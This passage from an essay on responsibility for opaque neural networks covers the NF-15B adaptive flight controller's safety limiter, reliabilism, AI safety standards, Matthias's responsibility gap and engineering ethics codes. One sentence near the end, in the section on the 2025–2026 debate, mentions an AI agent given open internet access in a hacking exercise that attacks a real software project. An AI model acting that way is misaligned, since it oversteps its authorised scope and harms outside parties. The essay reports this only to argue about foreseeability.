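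The monitor acted too late because it tracked the aircraft, which takes time to respond. Larson and colleagues describe a second safeguard, the floating limiter, which checks the command itself. It places a window around the command and moves the window slowly to follow it. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move. A command that keeps moving in one direction soon reaches the edge, and can then change only as fast as the window moves. At that point the network must stop learning and a timer starts. If the command is still at the edge when the timer runs out, the flight computers disconnect the network.

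In round numbers close to the settings for pitch, the window extends 50 units either side of its centre, drifts at 60 units a second and lets a command stay at its edge for a tenth of a second. If a fault makes the network output 300 units, the flight computers receive 50 at first and 56 a tenth of a second later, when they cut the network off.

| Simulated runaway in pitch | Peak without the limiter | Peak with the limiter |
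|---|---|---|
| Undamaged aircraft | about 10.5 g | about 2.3 g |
| With a failure of the small front wings | 11 g | about 2.5 g |
| With one tail surface frozen | 8.5 g | about 2.5 g |

The team then checked the strain on the airframe. They simulated each demanding manoeuvre repeatedly, starting a runaway half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If any run put more than 80 per cent of the design load on any part of the aircraft, they flew that test only if a further simulation, using a real pilot's recorded movements, showed a load of 80 per cent or less. The remaining 20 per cent allowed for errors in their load model and uncertainty about the network.

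None of this required anyone to know what the network had learned, but the engineers did need to know which commands were dangerous and how much load the fuselage could take, and they needed a conventional controller to fall back on. The limiter also had separate settings for each type and size of failure, with a tight window before the failure and different ones during and after it. The team could provide these settings because they were causing the simulated failures themselves. Real damage would not be identified in advance, and a window loose enough for every kind of damage would give less protection.

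A tight limiter also had drawbacks. In a few simulations, it cut off the network moments after the network was switched on. The pilot also had to avoid pulling the stick back faster than the window could drift.

### What the pilots found

Two test pilots flew the aircraft in formation with another, with the left half of the horizontal tail frozen at one of three angles. (The freezing was simulated by a fixed command.) They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent to 10 for loss of control. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report these ratings for precise position-keeping:

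| Tail angle | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| 0° | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2° | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4° | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

With no failure and no network, both pilots had given a rating of 2. Pilot A's change from 5 to 3 came from practice, which left less for the network to improve. With the network on, the pilots generally said that pitch response had improved, and pilot A said that in one case the aircraft felt much more like an undamaged one. But pilot B ran into a roll oscillation of the kind that a pilot's own corrections keep going. Overall, the network brought no consistent improvement.

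Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found out why. They put the weights from the end of each flight into a simple model and changed them one at a time. The fourth pitch weight, which fed the rolling motion into the pitch command, contributed by far the most to the problem. Setting it to zero made the roll response look normal again, but the stick's sideways movements then disturbed the pitch more. Increasing the size of one roll weight from 0.15 to its limit of 0.5 also fixed the problem, with no apparent drawback.

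The network had not made this change itself because the designers had made it ignore any error below a threshold, to keep it from learning from trivial errors. They set the threshold at 120 per cent of the errors seen in fairly vigorous simulated manoeuvres, and every roll error during the oscillation was below it. A lower threshold would let the network respond but could make it too sensitive.

This diagnosis is better than most engineers could hope for with a neural network. It was possible because this network was easier to interpret than most, with no hidden units that learned their own features. Each weight belonged to a quantity that the designers had picked, so "the fourth pitch weight is too large" had a definite meaning for the aircraft. Engineers in the control room could also watch the weights on a screen during flight. In a network that learns its own features, the same analysis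 might have pointed to a weight that nobody could interpret.

There was good evidence that the aircraft met the last of the four York criteria, because monitors and limits kept dangerous commands from the controls. It did less well on predictable and repeatable behaviour. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes write that the adaptive system was not always consistent, and pilot B's oscillation occurred with two of the three tail angles, although the aircraft's response without the network was practically the same for all three. The safety limits made it reasonable to fly the experiment but did not make the network work well, and the engineers had to go back to the weights to improve it.

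### Is a reliable process enough?

People often rely on things that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. Its record of results justified prescribing it, and one can make a similar case for relying on computers.

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) accept that people cannot follow every step of a large computer simulation. They argue that people are still justified in believing its results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism and list four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation of the program, tests of whether its results survive changes in the assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts. The F-15 team drew on all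 four to some extent.

"Most of the time" is too weak a standard for a flight controller. A reliabilist can ask for a higher rate, but the 3/n bound from the previous section means that no practical number of tests can establish the rates aviation demands. The F-15's engineers avoided this problem by using limits whose effect they could calculate. A reliabilist can count those limits as part of the process, but they add to the case only because somebody understands how they work.

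An older objection to reliabilism in general is what philosophers call the generality problem. Every result comes from many processes at once, and they differ in reliability. The pneumonia networks were reliable predictors for hospital patients, but they would very probably have been unreliable for deciding whether to send patients with asthma home. Someone has to decide which of these descriptions matters for a particular patient, and a good overall record doesn't settle that. Expert knowledge can help only if the expert can see the asthma rule, which brings back some of the explanation that reliabilism was meant to do without.

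Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, set a stricter standard, under which trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. A weather model can have the support of established theory, because its equations come from physics and were well supported before anyone ran the program. A trained network usually lacks that support, so trust in it has to depend more on its record.

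Even so, reliabilism seems right about decisions for which a failure rate is enough. Demanding an explanation for those decisions might make matters worse, because an extracted rule or a saliency map can misdescribe the network and still reassure people.

### When there is no safe limit

The F-15's safeguards depended on the engineers being able to say in advance which commands were dangerous, the flight computers being able to detect them in time, and there being something safe to switch to. Many uses of networks lack at least one of these conditions.

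A diagnostic network has two permitted outputs, "healthy" and "ill". Each is right for some patients and dangerous for others, so limiting the outputs can't prevent a dangerous diagnosis. A monitor could catch the errors only if it knew which patients were ill, and then the network would be unnecessary. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, argues more generally that if engineers could state the right behaviour for every input, they could probably write an ordinary program to produce it. In practice they state a broad aim, such as finding people in an image, and the training data serve as the detailed specification.

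Designers can sometimes choose which kind of mistake their system makes more often. Adelard gives the example of a face-recognition lock designed to refuse entry when in doubt. This is sensible for a store of nuclear material, but if the same lock were on the way to an emergency shut-off valve, neither wrongly refusing entry nor wrongly allowing it would be obviously safe.

A person or program monitoring an AI system may also intervene unnecessarily, because the system may reach its goal by an unusual route whose first steps look like a failure. Language models pose the opposite problem, since they can produce text that is wrong but plausible. Adelard holds that developers cannot in general remove this tendency, so the surrounding system has to detect and correct the errors. This is feasible if a program can check the answer, for instance by looking up a part number, but much harder if the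 answer is advice.

The usual fallback is a person, as in the advisory roles of the 1990s. This works only if the person can see that something is wrong and has time to act. The safety driver of an autonomous car has to notice that it is driving badly in time to stop it. A doctor who receives a diagnosis without reasons may have plenty of time but no way to tell that it is wrong. Calling a network "advisory" therefore doesn't show that it is safe, and the safety case needs evidence that people do catch its mistakes.

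### What standards and regulators ask for now

IEC 61508 still gave engineers little guidance on AI when its maintainers began work on a companion document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. The companion document grades each use of AI partly by how directly the AI can affect a safety function, so a network inside an emergency shutdown system ranks as more critical than one that only helped engineers design the system. It also grades each use by how far functional safety standards can be applied to the technology.

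KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article about the draft, criticises both. The first scale leaves out how dangerous the whole system is. The second depends on compliance with safety standards, although the draft was written because suitable standards were lacking. It also ignores features of the technology, such as deep networks being too complex for anyone to describe in full. ISO and IEC have since been drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, meant to turn guidance into requirements.

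Other bodies are adapting methods that engineers already use. In an HSE presentation that does not necessarily reflect HSE policy, Chambers (2025) proposes combining several of them for industrial AI, including guide-word studies and an analysis of the layers of protection between a fault and an accident. *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, from the IET, a British engineering institution, lists questions to ask about an AI component, including whether anyone can explain its output, whether it suits the task, whether it helps to identify failures and whether it copes with disturbance.

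In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The agency asks for evidence about the data and the training as well as the finished model. The guidance covers only models whose learning stops before approval, so it would not cover a controller like the F-15's, which learns in flight. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on formal specifications.

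Adelard takes a similar position on nuclear plants. To approve a system that keeps learning, an assessor would need to know that every change it could undergo is safe. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases, so it generally assumes fixed weights in its report.

Even for those, the usual British approach to nuclear software is hard to apply. It has two "legs": evidence that the developers did excellent work at every stage, and an independent assessment of the result. The first leg needs agreed good practice, but AI methods change too fast for much of it to become established. It also assumes that careful work at each step prevents or removes faults, but nobody can trace a trained network's error back to one faulty step.

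The second leg relies largely on black-box tests. A network's output is often unexpected for inputs between those tested, so Adelard considers tests alone very unlikely to give the confidence a nuclear plant requires. The report recommends examining the whole system, including its operators and monitors, before analysing the hazards of the AI component. Its proposed approaches are for cases where the whole system can accept or absorb the component's mistakes.

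## Does opacity excuse the designer?

A good safety case makes harm less likely but can't rule it out. When a trained network hurts someone, its designer may argue in defense that nobody could have known what it would do. Matthias turned this defense into a general argument in 2004. He used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where it would be unjust to blame anyone for the harm.

### The argument

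Matthias starts from the ordinary idea that people are responsible for an action only if they had control over it. To have control, they must know the particular facts surrounding the action and be free to choose among suitable alternatives. Matthias makes knowledge part of control, whereas philosophers often treat the two as separate conditions of responsibility.

With an ordinary machine, control passes from the maker to the user through the operating manual, which may be no more than common understanding. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because no user could expect that. Learning machines upset this arrangement, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

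1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. The makers of a learning machine can neither inspect what it has learned nor predict what it will do.
3. Its operators are in no better position.
4. Often no human expert can supervise it while it runs.
5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do their work.
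6. So there will be harms for which nobody can justly take the blame.

Matthias supports the claim about makers by tracing how control has passed in stages from the programmer to the machine and its surroundings. In an ordinary program, the programmer writes every statement and can explain and correct each one. With an expert system, the programmer no longer decides the order in which the program applies its rules, but can still read them. A neural network has no rules to read. With reinforcement learning, the machine keeps learning by trial and error while in use, so the programmer has to permit mistakes. In genetic programming, the machine writes the program itself. An autonomous agent may act out of its maker's sight, so that the maker hears of a fault only much later.

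This history combines three separate problems: the designer cannot read the program, the program keeps changing, and the designer is too far away to intervene. These problems have different remedies and may not excuse the designer equally.

### Opacity or online learning?

In the first of Matthias's four cases, a Mars rover stores a video image of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how difficult the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that caused the fall, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover chose its route from data it gathered after landing.

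The second case is a lift that adapts to a building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss a meeting at great cost. The maker replies that the lift had changed its own settings. In the third case, the lung-cancer classifier diagnoses a healthy patient with cancer. The last is an imagined version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can change how it walks. It learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. Matthias asks whether the maker, the parents or nobody is responsible, and leaves the question open.

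In each case, making everything the machine has learned readable shows how much of the excuse comes from opacity, and stopping the learning before the machine goes into use shows how much comes from online learning.

| Machine | If the makers could read what it learned | If it stopped learning before use |
|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | The excuse survives, because the deciding facts were on Mars | The excuse is weaker, because engineers could test the finished program, though not on Mars |
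| Lift | The excuse survives, because the building's traffic shapes the lift after its sale | The excuse mostly fails |
| Cancer classifier | Little changes, because the makers already knew that it would raise false alarms | Nothing changes, because the case does not depend on learning in use |
| Robot dog | The excuse survives, because the dog learns to gallop in the customer's home | The excuse mostly fails |

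The rover is the clearest example. Its store of pictures with difficulty scores is not opaque at all, since an engineer could look through it. But nobody could have known before the launch which pictures it would contain. Online learning provides the excuse in the rover, lift and dog cases. In the cancer case, the excuse comes from neither opacity nor online learning.

Online learning is also a weaker excuse than Matthias suggests, because a maker can limit what a machine is able to learn. A lift can learn where to wait while a fixed rule gives priority to any call more than three minutes old, and a robot dog can have a top speed. The F-15 team's limiter worked this way, and nobody needed to know what the network had learned. Matthias is right that a machine learning by trial and error has to make mistakes, but its designers can still choose which mistakes to allow. If they could easily have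 ruled out the harmful ones and did not, they had the control that responsibility requires.

The pneumonia networks are a better test of opacity as an excuse, because their weights were fixed. If a hospital had used the networks' predictions to send asthmatic patients home, the designers could truthfully have said that nobody had seen the asthma pattern in the weights. But the researchers treated opacity as a reason not to use the networks. Designers who know they can't read a network already have important information for deciding whether to release it.

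### Could anyone have looked?

Matthias states that people cannot look at the information stored in a network and can only infer it by applying test patterns. Taken literally, this was false in 2004, because researchers had already spent years finding recognisable patterns in hidden units and extracting rules from networks. Matthias cites none of the work on rule extraction. The omission is odd because Zhi-Hua Zhou, who built the lung-cancer classifier with three colleagues, also worked on rule extraction and wrote the 2004 paper that distinguished its two purposes.

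The limits of rule extraction support part of the claim that opacity excuses the designer. The rules Towell and Shavlik extracted, for example, usually failed to reproduce the network's mistakes. Questions of blame usually concern errors, so an engineer could have extracted rules conscientiously and still missed the one that led to the error.

But opacity excuses the makers only if they could not have learned enough to be responsible, and even a rough description can give a warning. Craven's tree for heart disease counted high blood sugar as a sign of health, which was a good reason to investigate. An engineer who never tried to extract such a tree can say only that the attempt might have failed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that denies there is a responsibility gap, gives the example of a driver who causes an accident by running a red light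 without knowing that this is forbidden, and who is responsible because she ought to have known.

Some opacity is also deliberate. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work on AI, distinguishes systems that nobody can explain from systems that their owners keep closed for commercial or strategic reasons. A company can hardly use its own secrecy as an excuse.

Matthias compares networks with people, whose minds nobody can inspect either, which is why societies use examinations and tests. But this comparison weakens his case, because a hospital that hires a surgeon based on her exam results is still responsible for choosing her carefully, even though it can't inspect her brain. Unlike a network, though, the surgeon can take the blame for her own mistakes. A dog may be a closer parallel. Its owner can't read its mind and nobody thinks the dog is morally guilty,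 yet people expect the owner to answer for it if it bites someone.

Opacity can therefore excuse designers only when they have examined the network with the methods available and tested it widely, and it still causes a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect.

### Accepting a known risk

The builders of the cancer classifier knew that it would make mistakes, and they chose which kind it would make more often. Suppose that 1,000 people have biopsies and 100 of them have cancer. (The numbers are invented.)

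| Setting | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 | 30 |
| Cautious | 2 | 150 |

Whoever picks the cautious setting prevents eight missed cancers and causes 120 more healthy people to receive a frightening diagnosis. They don't know which 120, but they exercise a form of control by deciding roughly how many there will be and what kind of harm they will suffer.

Matthias concludes that the programmer is not responsible, having done the best anyone could, provided that the machine's limitations were clear beforehand. These are good reasons not to blame the programmer, but they defend the programmer's choice as right, and someone who had no control would have no choice to defend. If a patient asks why this happened, a person can give a real answer, which is that the builders chose to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. Matthias comes close to admitting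 that there is such a choice in a footnote, where he writes that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

He rejects the suggestion that statistics can replace prediction. Even if 97 per cent of lifts perform within 1 per cent of their optimum, errors are still possible, so he considers the figure useless for deciding who is responsible. He is right that such a figure can hide large errors. If a lift makes 10,000 trips with an average wait of 30 seconds, the waits total 300,000 seconds. Stretching one of them to half an hour adds 1,770 seconds, or about 0.6 per cent, so the lift could strand the executive and still be within 1 per cent of its optimum.

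This shows that the maker should have measured the longest wait as well as the average, but not that the maker is responsible only if it gave a guarantee. No manufacturer can guarantee that every brake it sells will work, and if that were an excuse, nobody would be responsible for rare defects.

Matthias also concedes that the lift's maker may be responsible for selling it if the manual does not properly warn of the dangers, though he calls this "a different point". It is different because the maker would be at fault for the sale and not for the executive's lost half hour. But a maker can be at fault for failing to warn only if it knew of the danger or should have known, and the case for excusing the maker assumes that it lacked this knowledge.

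If the maker does give a warning, the owner of the building installs the lift knowing the risk. In *Killer Robots*, the best-known extension of the argument to weapons, Sparrow (2007) accepts that responsibility passes in the same way to those who send a system into battle after its manufacturers have made clear that it may attack the wrong targets.

A warning can pass responsibility to the owner only if it is specific. "This lift may occasionally leave a floor unserved for half an hour" lets the owner decide whether to keep an ordinary lift beside it, while "This lift may behave unpredictably" gives the owner almost nothing to act on. A maker that can offer only the vague warning has passed on very little of its responsibility. The executive, the patient and the child never accepted any risk, however good the manual was.

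### Supervision and necessity

According to Matthias, a person cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do, such as a car's navigation computer, or one that works too fast, such as the controller for 16 lifts in a 90-floor tower. He dismisses having an expert confirm each diagnosis made by a cancer classifier, because the classifier is for places without experts, and nobody would need it if an expert were available.

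This treats supervision as all or nothing. At the cautious setting above, the classifier flags 248 of the 1,000 samples, of which 98 are cancers and 150 are false alarms. A pathologist in a distant city could check only those 248. That would catch most of the false alarms, which are the errors that concern Matthias in this case.

He is right, though, that a supervisor in name only is no solution. In an experiment on human oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) compared people who had a meaningful choice before a drone crash with people who had none. Those without a choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash. These feelings don't settle what they were responsible for, but they seem reasonable. A person who can only watch lacks control, whatever their job title, so the question is then whether whoever gave them that job is to blame.

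The claim that society will not give up these machines is plausible for medicine and planetary exploration, but much less so for a galloping toy. It also leaves out ways to limit a learning machine without abandoning it, such as stopping its learning before sale, restricting what it may learn, or using it only where its mistakes do little harm.

### Tracing blame to the decision to deploy

The most common reply to Matthias is that someone chose to deploy the machine. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares this person to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control during the seizure, but she is responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can't predict its particular mistakes, but can foresee that it may kill civilians. The chapter concludes that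 lack of control does not by itself create a responsibility gap, though there may be one if nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

This seems like the right answer to the demand for control at the moment of harm. But the example is persuasive partly because the driver was reckless. Anyone who drives has a tiny chance of a first seizure, and nobody would blame a driver who had one. If a self-driving car is safer than a human driver, its passenger is more like the unlucky driver than the reckless one. Tracing the decision shows who took the risk, but that person's blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable.

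So there can be harms that nobody deserves blame for, but they are not new. Matthias describes a technician who steers a Mars vehicle by remote control, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) recount Simpson and Müller's similar point that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions.

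Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do not think this settles the matter for AI, because the dispute is largely about which precautions are reasonable. Simpson and Müller want the risk of failure to be as low as is technologically feasible, which could leave engineers to set the standard by which others judge them. Courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on the profession's opinion, partly because it can be biased or too conservative. A designer who did what everyone in the field does may therefore still be at fault.

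Blame also depends on who decided to release the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would blame a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. They consider it more controversial to blame the developers, who have less say in such decisions. Their caution is justified for a developer who reported the problem and was overruled, but less so for one who kept quiet.

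### Machines that choose their own targets

Sparrow's central case is more extreme than any of Matthias's. A robot aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own, such as the effort of guarding them. The programmers are responsible only if they were negligent. The commanding officer would take the blame for a decision that somebody or something else made. The robot can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. His argument therefore doesn't excuse anyone who deploys them anyway, since they would be doing wrong.

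Sparrow's argument depends on autonomy, not opacity. If a weapon is merely unpredictable, he thinks the officer who uses it may still be responsible for the result, as with long-range artillery, where an officer accepts that some shells will miss. The responsibility gap appears only when the machine really chooses its own targets, and Sparrow admits that the sense in which it "could" choose otherwise "must remain somewhat mysterious". He put the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007 in the same category as artillery. A lift or a cancer classifier surely belongs there too, so the argument does little to excuse its designer.

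Sparrow compares such robots to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are too young to bear the blame. When they kill civilians, he writes, nobody is responsible for the deaths. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the same example but concludes that the officer who armed the child is responsible. The second view is more convincing. A child's unpredictability is one of the reasons it is wrong to give the child a gun, so it can hardly excuse the person who did. Sparrow could answer that the officer is guilty of using child soldiers but not of the particular killing, much as Matthias separates selling the lift from stranding the executive. But it would be strange to say that the officer's guilt had nothing to do with the deaths.

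### What people want besides blame

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate has confused four problems:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People able to explain their decisions to one another | A doctor who can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
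| Public accountability | Officials able to explain their decisions to citizens | A welfare office that relies on a contractor's closed software |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise and meet their duty to prevent harm | An engineer who considers only the technical benefits |

Matthias's argument is about culpability, but opacity most directly undermines moral accountability, because a doctor can't pass on reasons that nobody has. Even so, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci deny that explainable AI is enough to close the responsibility gaps, or that it is always necessary. Experts may be able to explain a failure months later even if no one could have foreseen it. A manager who knowingly releases an unpredictable car is to blame whether or not anyone can explain its network.

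Kiener (2024) goes further in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to shrug and leave. In Kiener's view, people who cause or help to cause a harm they had a duty to guard against owe an answer for it, even if they did nothing wrong.

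In his AI example, Carol's software speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car crashes, and it would not have done so without both the software's error and the tyres. Carol and Dan each owe the victims an answer, which can simply be that they took care and that the failure was beyond their control. Neither has to explain the network to say this, so its opacity does not excuse them from answering.

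This does not refute Matthias, who asked whom one could justly blame. Kiener presents it as the best explanation of the lorry case, not as a proof, and other philosophers hold that the driver has nothing to answer for. But it describes well what many victims want, which is for somebody to come forward. Kiener acknowledges that having so many people responsible at once is a practical difficulty. Testers, designers and consultants might all sincerely apologise to a victim without any of them fixing the car.

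In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) denies that the technology creates any responsibility gap. Danaher (2022) summarises the reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace a harm to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fit target for blame, then it was a mistake to demand a culprit, so again there is no gap. The second half of the argument mostly renames the problem, since a harm with no one to blame is what Matthias meant by a gap, but it is a useful reminder that a harm doesn't always need a culprit. Tigard also thinks responsibility is flexible enough to extend, in some forms, to machines.

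Danaher finds some value in the gap because it could help with tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. Such choices are a heavy burden, and people often blame whoever makes them, whatever they choose. A machine can make these choices without suffering, but delegating them brings relief only if nobody then blames the people who delegated them.

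Danaher answers four objections. One draws on Di Nucci, who argues that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget remain as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when the outcome is painful, as when two parties take a dispute to an arbitrator. Another objection is that companies will use their machines to escape blame. Facebook, for instance, pointed to the complexity of its algorithms after they had helped advertisers to target antisemites. Danaher therefore wants people to discuss openly, before anything goes wrong, whether a choice is really tragic.

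Most of the errors that a designer has to answer for involve questions with a right answer, such as whether a biopsy contains cancer, rather than tragic choices. The closest thing to a tragic choice in that case is the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms, and a person makes it before the system is used on patients.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Many recent writers doubt that AI has added anything new. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gap reduces to older questions about collective agency and "many hands", the difficulty of dividing responsibility when many people contribute to a harm. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) trace it to old disputes in the theory of responsibility. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call the concept incoherent and think it distracts from the real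 problem of gaps in control. Their focus on control suits the lift and the robot dog, where the useful question is what limits the maker could have set.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a mirage. On this account, an AI system either meets all the conditions for bearing responsibility or meets none, and current systems meet none. Designers therefore answer for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use it, and operators for checking its output. This is a reasonable division of duties, and it counts against Matthias's statement that some errors belong to the machine and not to its designer. But a machine's inability to take blame doesn't mean that some human always deserves it, since the designers, deployers and operators may all have done their jobs well.

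*Closing the Responsibility Gap* recommends assigning responsibility in such cases primarily to people who had a certain kind of prior control and expected to benefit. This seems fairer as a way to decide who pays for the harm than as a way to decide who is guilty, because profiting from a machine is not in itself a fault.

AI agents that act on their own for long periods have revived the problem in another form. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent may keep running after its owner has died, or that its owner may hide behind shell companies. An owner who hides is still responsible, even if nobody can find them, so that case is not a gap in Matthias's sense. The owner's death comes closer to one, though the owner could have arranged for the agent to stop. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) continues the pessimistic line of argument, offering an impossibility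 theorem about governing groups of people and AI agents.

Matthias's strongest excuse has become less useful to the designers of current language models. Most of these models do not change their weights while in use, so their makers can't say that the product turned into something else after release. They can still plead opacity and the enormous variety of things people ask a model to do. But the knowledge condition concerns kinds of harm, and the list of known kinds keeps growing. A developer who gives an agent open internet access in a hacking exercise can no longer say, as one might have before July 2026, that nobody expected it to attack a real software project.

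## What an engineer owes when a network cannot be explained

Before releasing a network, an engineer has to ask what they owe the people it could hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes how Donald Gotterbarn, a writer on computer ethics, distinguished two ideas of responsibility. Negative responsibility is about who can escape blame, while positive responsibility is the obligation to consider how one's work will affect other people.

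Gotterbarn describes a programmer who was asked to make an X-ray machine move up and down a pole. The programmer did not consider that someone might be underneath. A technician set the machine to table height while a patient was still there, and it crushed the patient. The programmer's mistake was to ignore where the machine would be used. The builder of a neural network can consider where it will be used without examining its weights.

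### What the profession asked for in 1999

Gotterbarn also chaired the task force that wrote a code of ethics for software engineers, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society adopted. An earlier version listed duties concerning the product first. According to the IEEE Computer Society's October 1999 announcement, the final version listed duties to the public first because public safety was to take priority in any conflict.

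Under clause 1.03 of the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, engineers should not approve software without a "well-founded belief" that it meets its specification, passes suitable tests and is safe. The code also says that engineers should keep improving their understanding of the software they work on, but it doesn't require them to be able to explain the software before approving it.

Clause 1.03 still implies that an engineer must consider what could go wrong before believing that a system is safe. The belief is well founded only if it rests on reasons that someone else could check. Those reasons apply to a particular use, so the engineer has to keep the system within that use and tell users the limits of that use. The reasons can also go out of date, so somebody has to keep checking that they still hold. Without such reasons, the engineer should not approve the system.

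| Duty | Basis in the 1999 code | What it could mean for the pneumonia networks |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast hazards | Implied by 1.03 | Ask which patients a prediction could wrongly send home |
| Justify release | 1.03 | Show that patients do well when doctors act on the predictions |
| Disclose limits | 1.04 on dangers, 6.07 on accurate claims | State that every patient in the records had hospital treatment |
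| Restrict use | Implied by 1.03 | Let the networks advise on hospital patients only |
| Monitor | 6.08 on detecting and correcting errors | Count deaths among patients sent home |
| Withhold | Implied by 1.03 | Use a model that doctors can check |

An engineer can carry out all of these duties without explaining the network, though an explanation would help with the first. ACM (2018) addressed learning systems more directly when it revised its general code of ethics. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* quotes a passage on systems whose future risks nobody can reliably predict. Under this passage, the owners of such a system should reassess the risk frequently as the system changes in use, "or it should not be deployed".

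An employed engineer often can't withhold a product on their own. The 1999 code therefore calls for engineers to report dangers to the appropriate people or authorities, and forbids managers from punishing anyone for raising ethical concerns.

### How computing weakens accountability

These duties are of little use if nobody in particular has them. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that keep people from answering for harm done by computers. She and three co-authors returned to them in a paper on machine learning, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. (Its first author is not the Cooper of the pneumonia study.)

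Nissenbaum called the first barrier "many hands". In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor investigation of early accidents among the causes. Each failure might not have been fatal without the others, so the investigators found it hard to blame any one person. Machine learning involves even more people. One team may choose the data, another train the model and a third monitor it, and all of them may be building on a general-purpose model from another company that didn't know how they would use it.

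The second barrier is the belief that bugs are inevitable. Nissenbaum complained that people treat them as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". The excuse is more plausible for a trained network, because even a good classifier makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is 94 per cent accurate. Among 1,000 patients it will make about 60 mistakes, and its developers can describe each one as expected. If someone rejects that excuse for a particular patient, the developers can call the mistake a bug or, failing that, point out that the system is performing to specification. But somebody decided that 94 per cent was good enough, and that person can be asked to justify the decision.

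The third barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The fourth is ownership without liability. Software companies assert property rights over their products but use licences to disclaim responsibility for what those products do. Some also cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out.

All four barriers existed in ordinary software, so making networks readable would not remove them. A more direct remedy is to decide in advance who has which duty. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, propose that the safety case include diagrams connecting people and organisations to the decisions, actions and omissions they are responsible for. These diagrams can show an AI system as a cause of harm, but never as morally answerable for it.

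Such a diagram can show that a task has been assigned to nobody, or to the wrong person. Ryan and colleagues worry about operators becoming "liability sinks", who take the blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand well enough to correct. In a 2022 statement on responsible AI, the ACM says that operators should be responsible for their decisions whether or not they use algorithmic tools. This is fair to a doctor who knows where a diagnostic network tends to fail. But if the developers never disclosed the network's limits, they should bear much of the responsibility.

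### Does opacity lower the duty or raise it?

An engineer might argue that the duty to predict what a network will do is weaker when the network is opaque, because people can't be obliged to do the impossible, and nobody can predict every answer of a network they can't understand. On this view, engineers have done enough once they have tested the network as well as anyone could.

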